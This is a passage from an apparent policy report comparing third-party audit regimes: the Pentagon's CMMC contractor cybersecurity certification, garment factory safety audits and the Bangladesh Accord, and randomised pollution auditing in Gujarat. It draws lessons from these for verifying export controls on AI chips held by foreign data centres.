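In a poll of 300 defence contractors by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, fewer than 13% reported a score of 70 or more and the average was −23, according to IT Brew's *Virtually no defense contractors are meeting the DoD’s cybersecurity standards* (2022). Low scores evidently hadn't kept them out of defence work.

Later surveys asked different questions, and their results seem to contradict each other. In CyberSheath's *State of the DIB Report 2025* (2025), only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for assessment, down from 8% in 2023. In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* (2026), 96% were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny. Both companies profit if contractors feel unready, and Kiteworks counts using a government-authorised platform, which it sells, as part of the proof of readiness.

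More usefully, it also found that only 60% of the 273 contractors had a current score on file with the government, so at least 36% were confident in a score that they either hadn't submitted or hadn't kept up to date. Among the 104 European contractors, 43% had a current score on file, though 94% were confident in their score. Foreign companies working to an American standard, even in friendly countries, seem to have kept up with the paperwork less well than American ones.

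The Defense Department itself would have struggled to meet the requirements it sets for contractors. GAO found that the department's systems for this kind of information met 78% of them, according to PubK's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*.

### The certification programme

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began during the first Trump administration. Its original version had five levels and required most contractors to hire an outside assessor. Industry groups complained that it was too complex and rigid for small businesses. Some of the companies that funded the accreditation body would also later seek accreditation from it, which created a conflict of interest.

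The Biden administration cut the programme to three levels and let many more companies assess themselves. README reports the Pentagon's 2021 estimates of how many companies would fall into each group:

| Group | Companies | Planned check | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: routine contract data | 140,000 | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Level 2: less critical sensitive data | 40,000 | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
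| Level 2: data critical to national security | 40,000 | Private assessor | Self-assessment |
| Level 3: the most sensitive contracts | 500 | Private assessor, then DIBCAC | Self-assessment |

Government assessors can still visit selected companies during the suspension. The self-assessment phase started in November 2025, and the phase with private assessors was due to start on 10 November 2026.

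The supply of assessors was bound to be tight. By August 2026 there were just over 110 authorised firms, with about 1,100 certified assessors. If 40,000 companies needed a new certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete about 120 assessments a year. The rules require at least three certified assessors per assessment, so the 1,100 could form about 370 teams, each of which would have to finish an assessment roughly every ten days. The Cyber AB expected to have enough people by the end of 2028. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the Pentagon needed thousands of third-party assessors.

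A 2025 audit by the defence department's inspector general, which looked at 11 assessment firms, concluded that officials hadn't properly checked that firms were eligible before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*.

Cost did the most political damage. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), the Small Business Administration, a US agency, estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 if it needed an outside assessor and $388,600 if it could assess itself. If those figures are comparable, self-assessment still costs about two thirds as much as outside assessment. Contractors had been required to have the underlying security controls since 2017, so some complaints about the cost of certification were probably about the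 cost of controls they had already promised to have.

By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors, or 5% of the 40,000, had earned a certificate from a private assessor. In a 2026 study reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 63% of the contractors that had been through such an assessment said they passed the first time. That is much higher than DIBCAC's 25%, but it doesn't show that security improved across the industry. Companies that volunteer early tend to be the best prepared, and nearly all of those in the study had paid for outside help. They also chose and paid their assessors, whereas DIBCAC's assessors work for the government.

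### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and score themselves. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that more than half of those who responded to its request for comments supported the pause. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

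Cost aside, Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows where a company stands on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. She added that CMMC did nothing for the machines on a manufacturer's production line. Both criticisms are fair, but returning to self-assessment would fix neither. A company's own score also reflects a single day, and it usually comes from someone with a reason to be generous.

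The pause offers a rare chance to see how companies respond when a condition loosens. Within days, Kiteworks surveyed its 273 contractors. Almost all had already engaged a private assessor, but only 32% said they would continue voluntarily. More than half were bidding for work they had previously avoided, which suggests that the requirement had kept some companies out of the market rather than improving their security. The 32% figure reflects stated intentions, and Kiteworks sells compliance products, so the share that actually continued may be lower.

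For now, Pentagon contracts cannot require the cybersecurity certificates that some companies paid for early. The Cyber AB has asked the Pentagon to make sure those certificates keep their value. Data centre operators had a similar experience when the US government dropped the Diffusion Rule, and in both cases the companies that waited saved money.

### Penalties for a false score

The False Claims Act is the main legal threat to a contractor that lies about its cybersecurity. It lets the US government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and whistleblowers can receive part of what the government wins. The Justice Department began using the law against such contractors in 2021.

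LOGZONE, a logistics contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110. DIBCAC assessed the company in 2024 and gave it a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Kiteworks puts that score at −170, which means LOGZONE lost 280 of the 313 points it could lose. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the case, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The settlement equals about three quarters of the value of LOGZONE's two Navy contracts, which 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* puts at about $680,000 in total.

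That sounds severe, but the penalty also has to be likely. Suppose a small company saves $388,600, the Small Business Administration's upper figure for a firm that assesses itself, by ignoring the controls and claiming a perfect score. If it expects to pay what LOGZONE paid, cheating stops being worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught exceeds

388,600 / 507,144 = 77%.

Even if real compliance cost a tenth as much, the chance of being caught would have to be about 8%. DIBCAC's 220 assessments over three years covered about 0.3% of the 80,000 companies with sensitive data. A company that cheats faces more risk than that, because an angry employee can report it and it may also face legal fees and lost contracts. But Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes the LOGZONE settlement as the first of its kind to be publicly reported that fiscal year, which was already more than eight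 months old.

Self-assessment with rare penalties also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that spends money on security and truthfully reports a score of 85 competes for contracts against one that spends nothing and falsely reports 110. A speaker at a contracting event made the same complaint, according to PubK.

### Commercial certificates

Outside defence, companies usually show that they are secure with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls. In the more demanding version, the auditor tests samples of evidence covering several months, such as records showing that the company closed the accounts of staff who left. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, the auditor checks that the company has a working process for finding and dealing with its risks. The company decides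 which controls it needs and gives its reasons.

In both cases the company decides which systems the audit covers, then chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Researchers have tested the effects of this conflict of interest on pollution auditors in India. Companies have less choice over the 110 defence requirements, since every company has to meet all of them.

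Accusations against Delve, a US start-up valued at $300 million, suggest how these audits could fail. Delve sells software that helps companies get through them. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes this and says the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers have said they are moving to competitors.

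Nobody has proved the accusations. Oliver takes them seriously in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* because they are so specific, but he hasn't verified them. If they are true, hundreds of companies may have shown their customers worthless reports, and those customers had little way of noticing. Even an honest report can look like a template, so a buyer who reads only the report may not be able to tell careful work from fabrication.

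The Cyber AB still wants defence assessors to give credit for independent, accredited certificates, so that companies don't have to prove the same control twice. That would save money where the earlier audit was sound, but any weakness in that audit would carry over into the defence assessment.

### What a yearly attestation abroad would establish

The unused BIS guidelines for foreign data centres would have required a yearly attestation from a FedRAMP-accredited assessor, avoiding the worst weakness of the defence system. An honest assessor would be very unlikely to miss a gap like LOGZONE's, so a signed attestation would be good evidence that the site had working access controls, logs, guards and security updates on the days of the visit.

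An annual visit would be weaker evidence about the rest of the year than about the day of the visit. After passing its own assessment, the Cyber AB found that new software, new equipment and staff changes could undo what the assessor had approved. Under CMMC, a company that makes a significant change must pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages it from improving its systems. The Cyber AB suggests continuous monitoring and smaller assessments that cover only what has changed. At a data centre that adds thousands of chips every few months, the findings of an annual visit would soon be out of date.

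An attestation would also be weak evidence of who uses the chips. The NIST controls mainly protect against intruders and careless or dishonest staff, and they depend on the owner wanting to protect the site. If the owner let in a barred customer, that customer could log in with multi-factor authentication, and the access logs would show nothing irregular. The assessment would not cover chips that the owner had moved to another building.

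Prosecutors would also have less leverage over the owner of a foreign data centre that buys chips. The data centre isn't billing the US government, so the False Claims Act would generally not apply. BIS could impose export penalties or cut off supply, but a whistleblower at the site could not expect a share of a settlement.

No outside audit of G42 has been published, so its case is closer to self-assessment. G42 has much more money than most American contractors and knew that its chip supply might depend on its security, so it may well do better than they did. But only a quarter of the contractors that DIBCAC examined met a shorter list of requirements, even though most of them also had contracts to lose.

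## Safety audits in Bangladeshi and Pakistani garment factories

Clothing brands buy most of their goods from factories they don't own, and they usually require these suppliers to accept a code of conduct and let auditors check working conditions. In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, three weeks after the factory was certified as meeting such a standard. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people, a few months after an auditor had visited one of the factories inside. Brands and trade unions responded with the Bangladesh Accord, a much stricter inspection scheme that a successor body still runs. Its engineers have confirmed repairs to about four fifths of the hazards they found, though factory owners paid for most of the work.

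### Two factories that passed

The Karachi factory, Ali Enterprises, held an SA8000 certificate, which covers working conditions including fire safety. Social Accountability International, the nonprofit that owns the standard, doesn't inspect factories itself. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, RINA, an accredited Italian company, certified the factory without visiting it. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, an unaccredited company that approved an unusually high share of Pakistani factories. RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August.

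The fire broke out on 11 September. Many of those who died could not get out because the exits were locked (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*). Locked exits clearly breached the standard that the factory had just been judged to meet.

RINA maintains that the factory complied when the auditors came, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show very different conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days when auditors visited. If he is right, the auditors could have reported accurately and still certified a factory that normally had no extinguishers. The factory's German buyer, KiK, had also relied on earlier audits. In a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent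 firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings were left.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, audited Phantom Apparel, one of the factories in Rana Plaza, but did not examine the hazard, which was the building's structure. It got the job through the Business Social Compliance Initiative, according to TriplePundit. The audit was a "social audit", which covers matters such as child labour and working hours. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, TÜV Rheinland says nobody asked it to inspect the structure. The legal campaign group ECCHR argues in *More for show than safety* that the audit also failed to note child labour, discrimination against women and forced overtime, which a social audit is supposed to catch.

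Before the Rana Plaza collapse, a buyer could have asked auditors to check the building's structure. In May 2014, after the collapse, the audit firm Bureau Veritas wrote a structural report on a factory in Chittagong because a group of North American brands, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, had commissioned one (*Initial Structural Integrity Assessment Report*, 2014). What an inspector can find depends on what the order covers, and this probably also limited BIS when it checked Megaspeed in Singapore while the company's chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia.

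The audit firms have faced few consequences. In 2016, survivors and rights groups complained about the Phantom Apparel audit to a German government office that hears disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). A similar complaint about RINA in Italy led to months of mediation, but RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have paid the families and required the company to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

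### Who finds fewer violations

Two disasters can't show how well audits usually work. Locke, Qin and Brause studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005 in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* and found that monitoring alone had only limited results. Conditions improved significantly where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work better and raise quality, which addresses one cause of excessive overtime. Nike's audit scores could also mislead. *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain* describes two Mexican T-shirt factories that got very similar scores but had different working conditions.

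*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is the largest study of the auditors themselves. It uses records from one of the world's biggest audit firms, covering 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The study compares audits of the same factory, so that a factory's size, industry or location couldn't explain differences between audits, and it controls for general trends over time.

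| Feature of the audit | Change in the number of violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 5–6% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course taken by the best-trained auditor | 2% more |
| Unannounced visit, instead of announced | About 3% more, which could be chance |

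The auditors' employer told Short and colleagues that it assigned teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. If so, the differences in reported violations come from the auditors, not from sending certain teams to worse factories. Each effect is small, but multiplied together they mean that an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 17% fewer violations than a new mixed-gender team paid by the buyer. The study did not randomly assign who paid for the audits, so an experiment with pollution auditors in India gives stronger evidence on the effect of payment.

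The study counts only the violations that auditors recorded, so the true number is unknown. It also gives every violation the same weight, whether a locked exit or an unmarked aisle, so the 17% could be trivial or could include deadly hazards. Auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, which is encouraging, but the factory may have fixed its problems or its managers may have learned what to tidy away before a visit.

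In *Improving working conditions in global supply chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) again used thousands of audits, this time to study which factories improve. Suppliers improved more where misconduct was more likely to become public and where their buyers stood to lose more from exposure. They also improved more when the buyer's programme signalled a cooperative approach and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. These are correlations, but they suggest that combining a threat with help works better than either alone.

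Help with management can improve working conditions without making factories safer. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) examines Nike's effort to spread lean manufacturing, a way of cutting waste and giving workers more responsibility, in 11 developing countries. Among more than 300 factories, those that adopted it became 15 percentage points less likely to break standards that mostly concerned wages and hours, but health and safety didn't improve. Better scheduling can make long overtime unnecessary, but it doesn't lead factories to install fire doors.

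### A contract that binds the buyers

In May 2013, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and by July 2015 the number of brands had grown to 220. Most of the big European buyers joined, but a group of North American buyers set up a separate scheme with weaker commitments, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

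Under the Accord, each brand paid for the programme according to how much it bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. A committee of three company and three union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with inspections or reports unless the inspector was clearly corrupt or incompetent.

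The inspector's engineers visited a factory and wrote a report within two weeks. It went to the managers, the brands and the workers' representatives, and the inspector published it within six weeks, along with any repair plan. The brands then had to make the factory carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. If the factory closed for the work, it had to keep its staff employed and pay their regular income for up to six months. Workers could refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think was unsafe.

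A factory that refused to take part got a warning and then lost the brand's orders. The Clean Clothes Campaign explains that the penalty was collective in practice, because the chief inspector's decision could end a supplier's business with every Accord brand. Ordinary audits had carried no collective penalty, so a factory that failed one brand's audit could often sell to another.

The brands also had to agree prices and terms that made the repairs affordable, and could lend money or pay for the work directly. They promised to keep ordering from their main suppliers for at least two years, as long as the business remained viable and the factories complied. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the result in its home country's courts. The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million towards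 safety at its 150 supplier factories.

By March 2018 the Accord's engineers had found 131,953 hazards at 1,621 factories and verified the repair of 97,235 of them, or 74%, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018). In 2013, 97% of the factories had gates that were lockable or could block an escape, the hazard that trapped workers in Karachi. Almost all of those factories had dealt with it by 2018. Inspectors also called for the temporary evacuation of 50 buildings because they were so weak. Costlier work went more slowly. Some 823 factories still had no fire alarm system that met the code, and 1,247 were behind their original deadlines.

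The programme cost about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 per factory, which paid for 94 engineers as well as trainers and staff to handle complaints. Few audit programmes can afford that much, but it is little compared with the value of the clothes the factories make.

The Accord had excluded 96 factories by March 2018, about 6% of the number it then covered, and 133 by 2019, according to Just Style. Rough figures suggest that most owners chose to repair because exclusion would have cost them more. A 2016 study for the International Finance Corporation and the ILO, described by RMG Bangladesh, put the repairs already done at $294 million, the available loans at $187 million and the remaining gap at $448 million. The total of $929 million comes to about $246,000 for each of the 3,778 factories the study covered. Anner's survey of 223 suppliers found an average profit margin of 7.7%.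 At that margin, a factory selling $10 million of clothes a year to Accord brands would lose more profit in four months of exclusion than the repairs cost. A factory selling $1 million would take more than three years to lose as much, so a small owner might sensibly accept exclusion.

An excluded garment factory is hurt within weeks because it needs new orders to keep its sewing lines busy, but a data centre that loses its chip supplier keeps earning money from the chips it already has.

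### After the handover

In June 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. The Bangladeshi garment industry, brands and unions run it together, so factory owners now help govern the body that inspects them. According to The Daily Star, unions complained that the council isn't legally binding and that owners weren't compelled to make repairs. But factory owners weren't parties to the 2013 contract either. Brands put the pressure on them, and 248 brands are still legally bound by that contract's successor, according to the International Accord.

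The RMG Sustainability Council covered 1,773 factories at the end of June 2026, according to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Engineers had found 156,325 hazards since 2013, not counting boilers, and had verified repairs to 81% of them. The factories reported that they had finished 88%. The council revised its method in January 2026, so comparing these figures directly with those from 2018 could be misleading. Engineers found about 39% of the hazards in follow-up inspections, so even thorough first inspections missed many hazards, or conditions changed afterwards.

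The programme can miss serious hazards when its scope is too narrow. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* describes how the Accord left out boilers until one exploded at a factory called Multifabs, and then started a pilot programme. By June 2026 engineers had recorded 23,871 boiler hazards. Factories reported fixing 73% of them, but the council had verified only 13%. Much of that gap is probably a backlog, since regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. Until the engineers catch up, nobody can tell how many of the reported fixes were actually made.

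### Did the Accord cause the repairs?

Factories that supplied neither Accord nor Alliance members did much worse at fixing safety problems. The Bangladeshi government oversaw many of them. By February 2018, only 14% of the 754 factories in its programme had fixed more than half of their problems, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Accord factories had dealt with about 84% of their problems, and Alliance factories with 90%.

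Large brands tend to buy from bigger and better-run factories that can borrow money for repairs, which explains part of the contrast. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the brands hadn't simply picked safe factories. The Accord's engineers found on average more than 80 hazards at each factory.

The Alliance's result complicates the case for a binding contract. Its members had fewer legal obligations than the Accord's, especially financial ones, yet its factories reported a slightly higher repair rate. The Alliance also excluded more suppliers, 168 compared with the Accord's 96. The prospect of losing orders may therefore have mattered more to factory owners than whether unions could take a brand to arbitration. Arbitration may have mattered more for making brands keep their commitments, which the repair rates don't measure.

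The Alliance also made possible the best experiment on buyers' conditions. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed mainly on paper. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance first enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories, through a little training and six months of reports, calls and visits. The other half served as a comparison group until the Alliance enforced the law there too. Because the choice was random, the Alliance can't have produced the results by starting with factories that were already more likely to improve.

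Enforcement raised compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations, mostly because committees met more often and assessed more risks. A wider index of safety, which included an independent checklist, rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Official registers showed slightly more injuries, mainly minor ones, probably because people reported them more often. Wages, employment and productivity didn't fall.

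The improvements came almost entirely from factories that were already well managed. In badly managed ones, safety didn't improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This is a serious problem for using conditions to change careless recipients, who may lack the managers to carry out what they have promised. The benefits may also fade. Four to five months after the first measurement, the committees were still more active, but the difference in the safety index was no longer statistically significant. The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths, which are rare.

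Boudreau also cites a study by Amengual and Distelhorst of suppliers to the clothing company Gap. They compared factories that barely failed an audit with those that barely passed, which should be alike in most other ways. A failing grade led to better compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. That fits the Accord's experience and the limited results Nike got from monitoring alone.

Improvements at covered factories may not have spread to other factories. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights counted more than 7,100 factories producing for the garment sector (*Determining the True Cost of Remediating Bangladesh's RMG Sector*), and the council covers roughly a quarter of that number. Many of the others are small subcontractors, often in crowded buildings, that take overflow work from the main suppliers. An owner who faces expensive repairs can send more of the sewing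 to them.

The Accord had some influence beyond the factories it covered. After brands and unions signed it, the government made safety committees compulsory in every factory, though without the direct elections expected under the Accord. The number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza fell from 155 to 79 between 2014 and 2018. Brands and unions later took the model to Pakistan, where it covered more than 400 factories supplying 52 brands by August 2023, according to the International Accord's *Report of the Accord pilot safety assessments in Pakistan*.

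### Who paid for the repairs

Critics argue that Western brands took credit for safety while suppliers paid for it. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that factories financed most of the repairs, under pressure from buyers. Some raised their workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. Brands paid less over the same years. Anner found that the price of trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, even though cotton became more expensive in the later part of that period. Suppliers' profit margins fell by about 13% between 2011 and 2016.

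The largest American buyers joined the Alliance instead of the Accord, so the US price isn't a fair test of the Accord. But Anner's survey found that European buyers, who made up most of the Accord, paid 9% less in 2016 than in 2011. Some of that fall may have come before the Accord began in 2013, but it's still hard to reconcile with the buyers' promise to offer terms that made safety affordable.

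Safety improvements may also have lowered workers' wages. Bossavie and colleagues used six rounds of the national labour survey, from 2003 to 2016, to compare garment workers with workers in a blend of other industries whose earlier trends matched. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the Rana Plaza collapse. Women's wages rose at first, probably because the government raised the industry's minimum wage, but by 2016 they were 20–25% lower than the comparison predicted. These results reflect everything that changed after the collapse, in factories of every kind, so they can't show how much of the wage loss was due to the Accord. Boudreau's trial found no loss of wages, but it tested safety committees, which cost far less than equipment such as sprinkler systems.

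Defenders of the Accord can point to cases in which brands did pay. One factory says in International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* that the Accord covered 75% of the cost of its fire detection and protection system and arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The Accord chose that example for its own website, so it may not be typical. Anner, who documented the price squeeze, still calls the Accord a success, partly because it made buyers as well as suppliers responsible for the cost of safe buildings. The arbitration cases show that this duty could be enforced to some extent, although the $2.3 million settlement came to about $15,000 per factory, while repairs cost around $246,000 on average.

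The BIS guidelines for foreign data centres would have made the recipient pay the whole cost of compliance. A company as rich as G42 could afford it. A small cloud company in Southeast Asia would be more like the Bangladeshi factory with $1 million in sales, and would have no arbitrator to hold the United States to its commitments.

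## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and environmental certificates

Garment auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them, but the payer wasn't chosen at random. In 2009 and 2010, researchers and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, randomly chose about half of 473 polluting plants for a new audit system. The researchers picked these plants' auditors at random, a common fund paid the auditors, and a second team re-checked some of their measurements. False passes fell by about 80%, and the plants released less pollution. Studies of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental certificate, are harder to interpret because the companies that get it may differ from those that don't.

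### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's old system of pollution audits looked strict. The state's High Court introduced it in 1996, after the regulator's own inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules. Each highly polluting plant had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. They had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

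Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some plants and auditors said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

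### The experiment

The 473 plants were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones for comparison. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
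- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

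The colleges were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they weren't competing for the auditors' business. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Those visits showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

The widest gap was in particulates, the soot and dust that come out of a boiler's chimney. Auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants above the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. They reported such figures even for some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper than taking a measurement.

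| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: above the limit but passed by the auditor | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, but they had become much more honest. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

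About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11.

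The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report and so had little reason to change. When the regulator found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were threats of closure or orders to cut off the power, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

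In both years and under both sets of rules, 26% to 36% of plants submitted no audit report, despite the threat of disconnection. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit.

### Why the four changes came together

Each change would probably have been weak alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped an auditor win work even with some re-checks. If nobody had re-checked the readings, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee hadn't covered the cost of sampling, randomly assigned auditors would still have invented figures.

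The sample was also too small to test the parts separately. Testing every combination of just three changes would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each. The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not whether a cheaper version would have. It also can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, which was the open question in the garment audits.

There is some evidence about which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other such plants, so the fear of a re-check may work even when the plant still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues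 call this second piece of evidence tentative.

The new system cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought an estimated $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, again with strong caveats. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might learn to collude with the colleges. The auditors visited by appointment, so a plant could run its filters that day. But the colleges came without warning, and the new rules still exposed far more violations.

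### Choosing which plants to inspect

The same researchers ran a second trial with the regulator at the same time, testing whether more frequent inspections by the regulator itself would make plants cleaner. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

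One reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In simulations based on the trial, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure is less certain than the trial's direct result because it depends on a model of how the regulator and the plants behave.

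The regulator still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further. Audit reports put nearly three quarters of plants just under the particulate limit, so the regulator could hardly use them to target its inspections well. Honest audits would also have made those inspections more useful.

Assigning auditors to plants at random helped in one trial because plants could no longer choose their own auditors. Selecting plants for inspection at random did little in the other trial because it kept inspectors, who may know something useful, from choosing which plants to visit.

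Export officials with few inspectors face the same choice. Suppose 100 foreign data centres hold advanced chips, ten of them are secretly passing chips on, and officials can visit 20. Random visits would reach two of the ten on average. If import records and electricity use point to 25 suspicious sites that include six of the ten, visiting 20 of those sites would reach about five. The four offenders outside that group would get no visit, so it would make sense to keep a few random visits. Random visits also show how common violations are, which the Pentagon's assessments of contractors couldn't do.

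### A certificate for having a system

The International Organization for Standardization introduced ISO 14001, its environmental management standard, in 1996. To earn the certificate, a site must review its effect on the environment, write a plan, make named people responsible and set up a way to correct problems. It doesn't have to keep its pollution below a set limit or show that it breaks the law less often than before. An outside auditor normally checks the system each year, as with the security certificates that companies buy.

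Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of ISO 14001 certification at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. They think companies pay it mainly for the reputation. A manager told them that the local newspaper had praised the certificate, and another site flew an ISO 14001 flag. Their main question was whether certified sites then obeyed the law better. They studied 3,709 US facilities under federal clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by December 2001, and recorded the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each was out of compliance.

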